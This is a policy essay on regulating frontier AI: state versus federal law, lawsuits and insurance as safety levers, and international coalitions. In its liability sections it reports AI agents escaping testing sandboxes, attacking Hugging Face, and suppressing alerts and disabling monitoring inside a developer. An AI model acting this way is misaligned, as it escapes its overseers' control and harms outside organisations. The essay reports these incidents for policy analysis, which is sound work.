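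An executive order cannot repeal a state's law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, including a Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state AI laws as already displaced by federal rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). His argument is well founded, because under the Constitution normally only a valid federal law, or a regulation that Congress authorised, can override a state law.

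But federal pressure can work without a win in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any judge ruled. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports much like California's. The White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter did Fiefia no visible harm with voters, who later chose him over a sitting senator by more than two to one in his party's primary.

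The most likely national law has meanwhile become friendlier to the states. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against such a three-year freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quoted him objecting at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the core of California's approach.

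On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn this ban into a minimum standard. States could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without him, and that the new version would also require companies to disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement.

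In January the Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. That is enough to block a law that only weakens California's rules, but overriding a veto would take about 30 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. So the federal government probably won't replace the state laws or improve on them much in the next two years.

Even if federal law set only a floor that states could exceed, lawyers would still have to settle which law was more protective. California, for example, might require a report within 48 hours for a narrow set of incidents, while federal law allowed five days for a wider set. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time, so that a company would follow the shorter deadline and the wider definition of an incident.

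### A patchwork of rules

Technology companies often complain that they will have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association's economist also estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue, because he assumes pre-emption would speed up the adoption of AI.

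The count includes every kind of AI bill. Only a handful concern frontier developers, and those are fairly similar. Fiefia's bill in Utah used the same computing threshold as California's law, the same $500 million revenue line for the heaviest duties and the same 15-day deadline. The 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* held that a state could align its rules with others' and still protect its citizens (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*).

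A company can usually deal with different deadlines by meeting the shortest one, but rules that contradict each other are a real problem. Matt Schruers, who heads the industry association, gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages and also restrict the information they would need to do it. Containment rules could conflict in the same way if one state required a company to preserve an escaped model for inspectors and another required it to delete every copy. States could prevent most such conflicts by adopting a common text, as they already do for much of their commercial law.

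Schruers also worries about the cost to small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states with strict laws. That is a fair criticism of broad AI laws, but companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of SB 53, and almost no small business trains a model with 10^26 operations.

### Moving away, and the limits of a state's reach

A developer could threaten to leave California. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, so the state has a lot of influence but also a lot to lose. Moving a headquarters is easier than moving staff. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but kept much of its engineering in California because the engineers were there. Wiblin argues that AI companies could not move their researchers within a few months. Over five or ten years they could,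 and if a state made its rules pointlessly expensive, new laboratories would probably open elsewhere.

Leaving California would not free a company from laws that apply to anyone who does business there. But the state's authority over a company that has left is less certain, because American courts limit how far one state can regulate conduct in another. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pigs lived in other states. That decision supports California's power to set conditions for products sold there more than it supports an order to stop training an unreleased model in a Texas data centre, especially if the company has also moved its headquarters to Texas.

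California would have the strongest case for such an order as long as the people running the training are in San Francisco. Its lawmakers could also tie the rule to sales, for example by barring a company from selling any model in the state unless it had followed the containment standard during training. Companies might also challenge the reporting duties on free-speech grounds and argue that a shutdown without a prior hearing denies them due process. A quick hearing after the order would answer much of the due process objection.

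The EU has no such constitutional problem with foreign companies, but it has trouble enforcing its decisions against a developer with no office, staff or money in Europe. It could order internet providers to block the developer's service, but it could do little about a Chinese model that Europeans had already downloaded, and fining the model's maker might achieve nothing. The EU has the most influence over companies that want to stay in its market, which for now include the leading American ones.

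### Laws that exist only on paper

A state law can fail even if no court strikes it down. The most common cause is probably a lack of money, because legislators like passing safety laws more than funding inspectors. If the Office of Emergency Services receives a hundred incident reports in a year and investigates none, companies will soon put less effort into writing them. The state could publish how many reports it received, how many it followed up and how long the follow-ups took.

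The computing figures deserve particular suspicion. If a company's reported share of automated research falls while its models keep improving as fast as before, the company may have become more efficient or may have reported the work under another heading. An evaluator with access to its internal records should be able to tell which.

Foreign market rules are losing influence if companies increasingly sell a separate version of their models in the strict market, or sell nothing there, without changing how they train them. Europeans might then be a little safer from a bad product, but an agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could still reach their computers.

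## Using courts and insurers

If an escaped AI agent damages someone's computers, the owner can sue the developer without waiting for a new AI law. Courts would use rules they have applied to railways, factories and drug companies for generations. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and so does its insurer, which may have to pay instead. But both have less reason to care about damage beyond what they could ever pay, and the damage from the worst AI disasters would exceed that amount.

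### The grounds for a lawsuit

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer's own records may help. If they show that engineers warned that a sandbox was not secure and managers ran the test anyway, the company would struggle to argue that the model's escape was unforeseeable. Negligence law covers testing as well as sales, so a victim can sue over harm caused by an unreleased model.

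However, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, and nearby businesses lost many of their customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income in a negligence claim, because the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. A shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent disabled its supplier's computers could have the same problem.

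Under product liability, a victim has to prove that a product was defective, but often not that its maker was careless. Software companies have long argued that their code is not a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any higher court had ruled on whether code is a product. Product liability is also little use against dangerous training, since it normally applies only once a company has supplied the product to someone.

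A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or a safe road. A government can ask a court to stop it before the worst harm occurs. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Paint makers had to pay several Californian cities and counties for promoting lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Breaking into other people's computers looks more like a traditional nuisance than selling paint does, although a judge would have to accept that much of the public shares the danger.

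State attorneys general can bring nuisance cases and enforce consumer protection laws. They do not have to show that the state lost money, and unlike many victims, they do not depend on the developer's services. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) reported that the suit made ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and sought up to $10,000 per violation. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

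### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI over how it tests unreleased models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed sandbox. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

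Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

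The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money it acquired unfairly. It also wants $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not necessarily all attacks. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. But Californian judges can count each person a company misled as a violation. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Even so, a court order on testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

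No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but courts have long refused to treat an industry's habits as proof of care. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried good radios then, but the judges thought the whole trade might have fallen behind.

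The lawsuit could also reveal facts that OpenAI has kept from its evaluators. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, his lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. A judge could order the company to hand over relevant Slack messages, which its outside evaluators cannot read.

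Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Other developers may therefore decide it is safer to publish less, or to keep their engineers from recording such problems. Protecting accident reports from use in court would reduce this risk, as long as victims could still get the underlying logs.

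Days before California sued, four non-profit groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent catastrophe. They rely heavily on warnings from the companies' own executives. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be hard for groups worried mainly about future harm. A judge would also find it much easier to order one company to repair a known fault than to decide how five rivals should develop AI.

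### How an insurer becomes a regulator

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. To protect itself, an insurer may inspect its customers, refuse the riskiest, make them pay part of each loss or charge them according to their risk. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance makes the world safer only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

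Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If better isolation would cut the chance to 2%, the expected cost falls to $4 million, and the insurer can offer a discount of up to $6 million. The developer then has a reason to buy any isolation that costs less than the discount. The insurer could also require the developer to follow a containment standard, and refuse to pay if the developer skipped the required checks before resuming work after an escape.

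Trout expects this to work best for large accidents that hurt outsiders, who, unlike customers, cannot leave a company whose product hurts them. Seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, he published the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

Insurers did this successfully with steam boilers in the nineteenth century. Boilers exploded often, and well over a thousand people died when the steamboat Sultana's boilers exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the following year. Its engineers inspected each boiler before the company would insure it and continued to inspect it afterwards. For much of its history, the company spent more on inspections than on claims.

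Boilers suited this approach because there were thousands of similar ones, an inspector could see corrosion or test a valve, and explosions were frequent enough for the company to learn what caused them. But the company could only inspect boilers whose owners bought its policies or asked for its help, so it took a law to bind every owner. Massachusetts made boiler rules compulsory after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, and a national engineering code followed a decade later. The insurers' experience helped engineers write better rules.

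### Nuclear insurance in layers

Nuclear power posed a problem more like that of AI, because a single accident could cost more than any operator or insurer could pay. The US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but the companies feared costs on that scale. The paper *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) traces the American solution, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, to this fear. The Act originally combined $60 million of private insurance with up to $500 million from the government. It was meant to get reactors built as well as to compensate victims.

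Since then, operators have taken over the government's layer for large reactors. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The operator's insurance also pays when a supplier was at fault, so victims do not have to work out whom to sue. After a serious accident, they do not have to prove fault. If the money runs out, Congress has to decide what to do.

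The insurers have never paid close to that much. They paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at about ¥8 trillion, or roughly $70 billion, over four times what the American system provides. Critics see the limit as a subsidy because an operator would not pay for the worst of the damage.

Sharing the cost gives operators another reason to care about each other's safety, but the effect of the insurance is hard to separate from that of the federal regulator.

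### Where insurers did little

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI. In the late 2010s, many insurers competed for customers with low prices and short questionnaires, and rarely checked the answers in depth. They sharply raised prices and required basic precautions, such as a second login step, only after ransomware claims soared in 2020 and 2021. Trout reports that critics of regulation by insurance also accuse insurers of encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information that could help a plaintiff. Hiding it may reduce what the insurer pays for one breach but leave other companies open to the same attack.

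A rich company may also avoid outside insurers. When its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, BP was insured through a captive, an insurance company that it owned. The captive's cover was limited to $700 million, and the disaster eventually cost BP around $65 billion. BP had its own money at stake and survived the loss, but no independent insurer had billions of dollars at risk as a reason to question how BP was drilling the well.

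### Harm larger than the developer

If a training run has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected loss is $1 billion. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It would therefore lose money by buying a $500 million safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm worth twice its cost. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full judgment a court might award against it.

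The gap depends on how much money the developer has. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's share prospectus. The table assumes a 1% chance of each harm.

| Harm | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to a developer with $20 billion | Expected loss to a developer with $131 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
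| $100 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $200 million | $1.31 billion |

On paper, Anthropic could pay for the $100 billion disaster. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money. Shareholders have a further reason for caution, because they could lose most of the value of a company expected to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That reason is weaker if they believe falling behind in the race would also destroy the company.

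### Making developers count the whole loss

One remedy is to make developers buy enough insurance to cover the harm they could cause. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion for the risk, so the $500 million safeguard would pay for itself through a lower premium. Trout thinks this needs a law, because a company gains little from insuring losses it will never have to pay.

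Some evidence suggests that compulsory cover works. In a 2019 paper, the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers buy bonds to cover the cost of cleaning up their wells. He found that small producers did less environmental damage and pumped less, while most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. A similar law for AI might drive out the least careful developers, but it would also leave fewer competitors.

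Trout would limit compulsory cover to catastrophes and ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. He wants a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, so that companies could not shop around for the laxest inspector. But developers who own their insurer might press it to be lenient. The insurer would also have almost no past claims to base its prices on. If one expert puts the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1% and another at 5%, the fair price is between $100 million and $5 billion. The insurer would struggle to reward a safeguard with a lower premium when nobody can say whether the safeguard has reduced the risk.

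Insurers may not have the money either. All the natural disasters of 2024 cost the world's insurers about $137 billion, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re, and AI developers would want cover for nearly that much for a single accident. A policy with a lower limit would be easier to sell but would leave some of the harm uncovered. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout suggests capping a developer's liability well above what it could pay on its own. Even an imperfect cap at that level would be an improvement, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays to a lower amount.

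In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been far worse, he wants courts to add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Suppose the same training run also had a 20% chance of a smaller accident that does $5 million of damage and exposes the same fault. If the court added $4 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer would expect to pay 20% of $4 billion, or $800 million, which equals the part of the risk it would otherwise ignore. The developer could also afford to pay, because the catastrophe has not happened.

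But $4 billion is 800 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would limit them to about $45 million here. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so its legislature would have to change the law to allow them for ordinary dangerous mistakes, as Weil wants. Insurers cannot cover punitive damages in California, so they would have no financial reason to look for the faults that lead to them. Jurors would have to guess the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, with less information than an insurer. And if an escaped model causes no damage, there may be nobody who can sue.

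A third remedy is a pool like the nuclear one, in which all developers pay for each other's accidents. To reach $100 billion, six developers would have to promise almost $17 billion each. The richest could afford that, but a smaller one might go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake. Members would also have to pay when an AI disaster was scaring off their customers and perhaps leading governments to shut down their models.

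The policy or pool would also have to specify what it covers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) supports the comparison with nuclear power but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* says that insurers and developers might argue over what counts as an "AI incident". A policy could avoid much of that dispute by using a containment standard's definition of an escape.

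### What insurers are doing about AI

So far, insurers have mostly looked for ways to avoid this risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

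Others see a new market. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than promised, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this mixture of exclusions and special policies to the early market for insurance against hacking. These policies mainly protect businesses from the mistakes of the AI they use. By Trout's own reasoning, insurance adds less in such cases, because companies already lose customers when their products are bad.

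Frontier AI developers still have little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 0.3% of a $100 billion claim. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover.

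Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even an ordinary legal claim, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also promised some customers that it will pay for certain losses without any upper limit. Those promises give it a strong reason to protect its customers, but they don't help a stranger whose network its agents attack.

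### Signs that liability is not working

An insurer that sells cover to a frontier developer without examining its laboratory creates moral hazard and does very little for safety. Insurers could publish how much of each premium they spend on inspections, how often they have made a developer change something, and whether they have ever refused cover. If every developer pays about the same price whatever its record, the insurer is probably not measuring the risk.

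Settlements can compensate victims and still hide what went wrong. The terms of Character.AI's settlements were not disclosed, so other developers could learn little from them. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, by contrast, it made them open tens of millions of pages of internal documents to the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand the same of OpenAI. He may feel some pressure to settle quietly because AI brings so much investment to the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

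Courts may also be too slow. Santa Clara County sued the lead paint makers in 2000, but the case didn't end until 2019, with a $305 million settlement. By then, many of the children it was about had grown up. A disaster that killed millions could leave no company able to pay and perhaps no working court to hear the case. A judge can act much faster by issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. To get one against OpenAI, Bonta would probably have to show that its testing is still dangerous despite the changes it says it has made since July.

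## Building a coalition of willing governments

A court order binds only the companies in the case, but a group of governments can set the same conditions for every developer that wants to do business with any of them. The group can start without the United States or China, though its effect on American and Chinese laboratories, if any, depends on what it can withhold. Earlier coalitions have restricted trade with outsiders, shamed them, or warned banks about them, with very different results.

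### How the Montreal Protocol drew in almost everyone

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases in refrigerators and spray cans, within about a decade. They later tightened this to a near-complete ban.

The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the gases in 1986, so no country had to make cuts while most of the world carried on as before. The signatories reached the threshold quickly, and the protocol came into force on 1 January 1989.

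A year later, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. They then extended the ban to products containing the gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and also stopped selling CFCs to outsiders. A country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, and it lost more each time another country joined. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the usual example of a country that the trade limits persuaded.

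Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol, so they got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their additional costs. Donors set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol is a seriously limited precedent for AI. The United States, the biggest producer of CFCs, wanted the agreement, and DuPont, the biggest manufacturer, expected to sell the substitutes. The protocol is therefore good evidence that a coalition can draw in reluctant outsiders when the largest producer is already a member, but much weaker evidence that smaller countries can draw in the largest producer.

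### Why Kyoto did less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average from their 1990 levels. To take effect, it had to be ratified by 55 countries, including rich countries responsible for 55% of the rich world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions. Its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any deal that spared developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

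Without the United States, the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol came into force in February 2005, more than seven years after the Kyoto conference.

The Kyoto Protocol placed no limits on trade with non-members. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could leave before then. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. By 2012 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were roughly 50% higher than in 1990.

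The availability of substitutes, as well as trade limits, helps explain the difference between the two agreements. Chemical companies could replace CFCs within a few years, while entire economies ran on coal, oil and gas. AI looks more like fossil fuels here, because no developer can yet buy a safe model that performs as well as a dangerous one.

The thresholds also show the danger of setting one too high. A high threshold protects the first members, but it lets the last large holdout demand concessions for joining. If an AI agreement needed members that together host most of the world's frontier developers, the United States could block it alone. A threshold based on the members' share of the market for AI would avoid giving any one country that power.

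### The landmine ban

In 1996, governments negotiating in Geneva tried to restrict anti-personnel landmines, but any one of them could block a decision, and they agreed only on weak limits. On 5 October, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return by December 1997 to sign a complete ban. He had not cleared the invitation with most of them, and it astonished many diplomats.

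Austria drafted the treaty text and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations had founded in 1992, brought survivors and surgeons to meet officials and took part in the talks. A two-thirds majority could decide a disputed point in Oslo, so no government had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed the treaty.

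Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out too, but the members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, though the end of several wars and the clearing of old minefields also contributed. By 2024, casualties had risen again because of wars in Ukraine, Syria and Myanmar. The United States never joined but almost stopped using anti-personnel mines, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

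In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, and none of them faced a penalty.

Eight months after Finland left the landmine treaty, its president helped to launch the largest joint government appeal so far for control of advanced AI. A government can sincerely support restraint in one field and abandon it in another when a neighbour looks threatening. Shame worked on countries that had little use for mines, but governments expect to gain much more from advanced AI, so shame alone will probably restrain them for less time.

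### Listing countries without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, set it up in 1989 with a few other governments. It has no treaty, but its members agree on 40 recommendations, revise them when criminals change their methods, and check each other's progress.

Experts from several countries visit the country under review, interview officials and bankers, and rate both its laws and how well they work. The members then discuss the experts' report. A country with serious gaps has to agree to a plan for closing them, and the task force puts it on a public "grey list" until the gaps are closed. A shorter "black list" names the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

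The grey list does not forbid business with a country, but banks have to examine customers there more closely. This costs money, and some banks decide that the business is no longer worth the trouble. In 2021, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) studied 89 emerging and developing economies over the period 2000 to 2017. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of national output after a country was put on the list.

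This effect is surprisingly large for a list, and there is some reason to be cautious about its size. Countries often get onto the list during corruption or political trouble that would deter investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to account for this by using a statistical method to choose which of many other influences to control for. Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of earlier tax haven blacklists found no consistent effect on investment.

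Countries change their laws to get off the list, but it is harder to show that money laundering falls afterwards. The list's effect also depends on the members' banks, since a large part of the world's payments passes through New York, London or Frankfurt. A list of countries with poor AI oversight would have no such effect unless someone acted on it, for example if insurers charged more to cover developers from listed countries or governments stopped buying from those developers.

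The task force also shows that a coalition gives up speed and flexibility by choosing a treaty. Its members can change a recommendation at a meeting, but a treaty amendment may need the approval of dozens of parliaments. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. An informal body can start within months and keep up with a fast-changing technology, but a new government can ignore it just as quickly, without giving notice.

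### Climate clubs

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that did nothing still benefited from other countries' emissions cuts. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed addressing this with a "climate club", whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members to make staying out expensive.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, any club that demanded large emissions cuts collapsed, because each member did better by leaving. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was too low to do this. A coalition that wants broad membership therefore has to keep its demands small or impose heavy penalties on those that stay out.

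Germany and its G7 partners created a Climate Club in 2022, but it imposes neither the tariff Nordhaus proposed nor any other penalty on countries outside it. It had 36 members by the end of 2023. Nordhaus acknowledged that a general tariff like his would also break world trade rules unless governments changed them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify governments, rather than companies, for enforcing minimum safety standards at home. Members would refuse imports that contained AI from uncertified countries or relied on it anywhere in their supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with frontier developers would not have to let foreign inspectors see the developers' secrets.

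Coalition members are often tempted to leave enforcement to others, since each loses trade when it shuts out a supplier. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a country only if its own laws already contain the import ban, so a government that relaxed the ban would risk losing its own certificate.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with them. It would be even harder to find out whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design a car part. Restricting the AI service itself and government purchases of it would be more realistic.

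### How large a coalition has to be

Suppose a country gains 10 a year by staying outside a coalition, because its AI developers avoid the cost of following the coalition's rules. It also sells AI services worth 50 a year abroad, with a share *s* of those sales going to coalition members. If the coalition shuts out non-members, the country loses 50*s* a year by staying out. It does better to join when 50*s* is greater than 10, or when members account for more than 20% of its foreign sales.

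This assumes that the country loses the full value of each sale. If only 40% of the revenue is profit, it loses 20*s*, and the coalition needs more than 50% of the sales. But the coalition could also offer help worth 4 a year, as Montreal's fund did for poorer countries. The gain from staying out then falls to 6, and in the original example 12% of sales is enough.

A coalition can also grow in steps. If it starts with 15% of the market, a country that requires 12% before joining will join, but one that requires 20% will not yet. If the first country adds 7% of the market, the coalition reaches 22% and the second country joins too. A coalition that starts with 10% persuades neither. This is a good reason to copy the Montreal Protocol and let the trade limits begin only once members control a certain share of the market.

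No coalition can win this way if the country expects to gain more by staying out than its total foreign sales of 50, since that is the most it can lose. A government that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the century may well expect such a gain. Market pressure should therefore work better on companies, and on governments that mainly care about trade, than on a president who thinks he is competing for supremacy.

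### Who has come forward

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it could do by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | Appeal to companies and governments |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society signatories | Collect voluntary promises |
| Technology Stability Board | Canada, in talks with allies | Nothing, since it did not exist |
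| Network of AI institutes | Public testing bodies, including American and British ones | Compare methods and run joint tests |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Publish evidence and hold discussions |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and other news reports put the number of countries at 21. The text on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries, since two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

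The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious accidents, and they ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when a model's abilities cross a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify a threshold.

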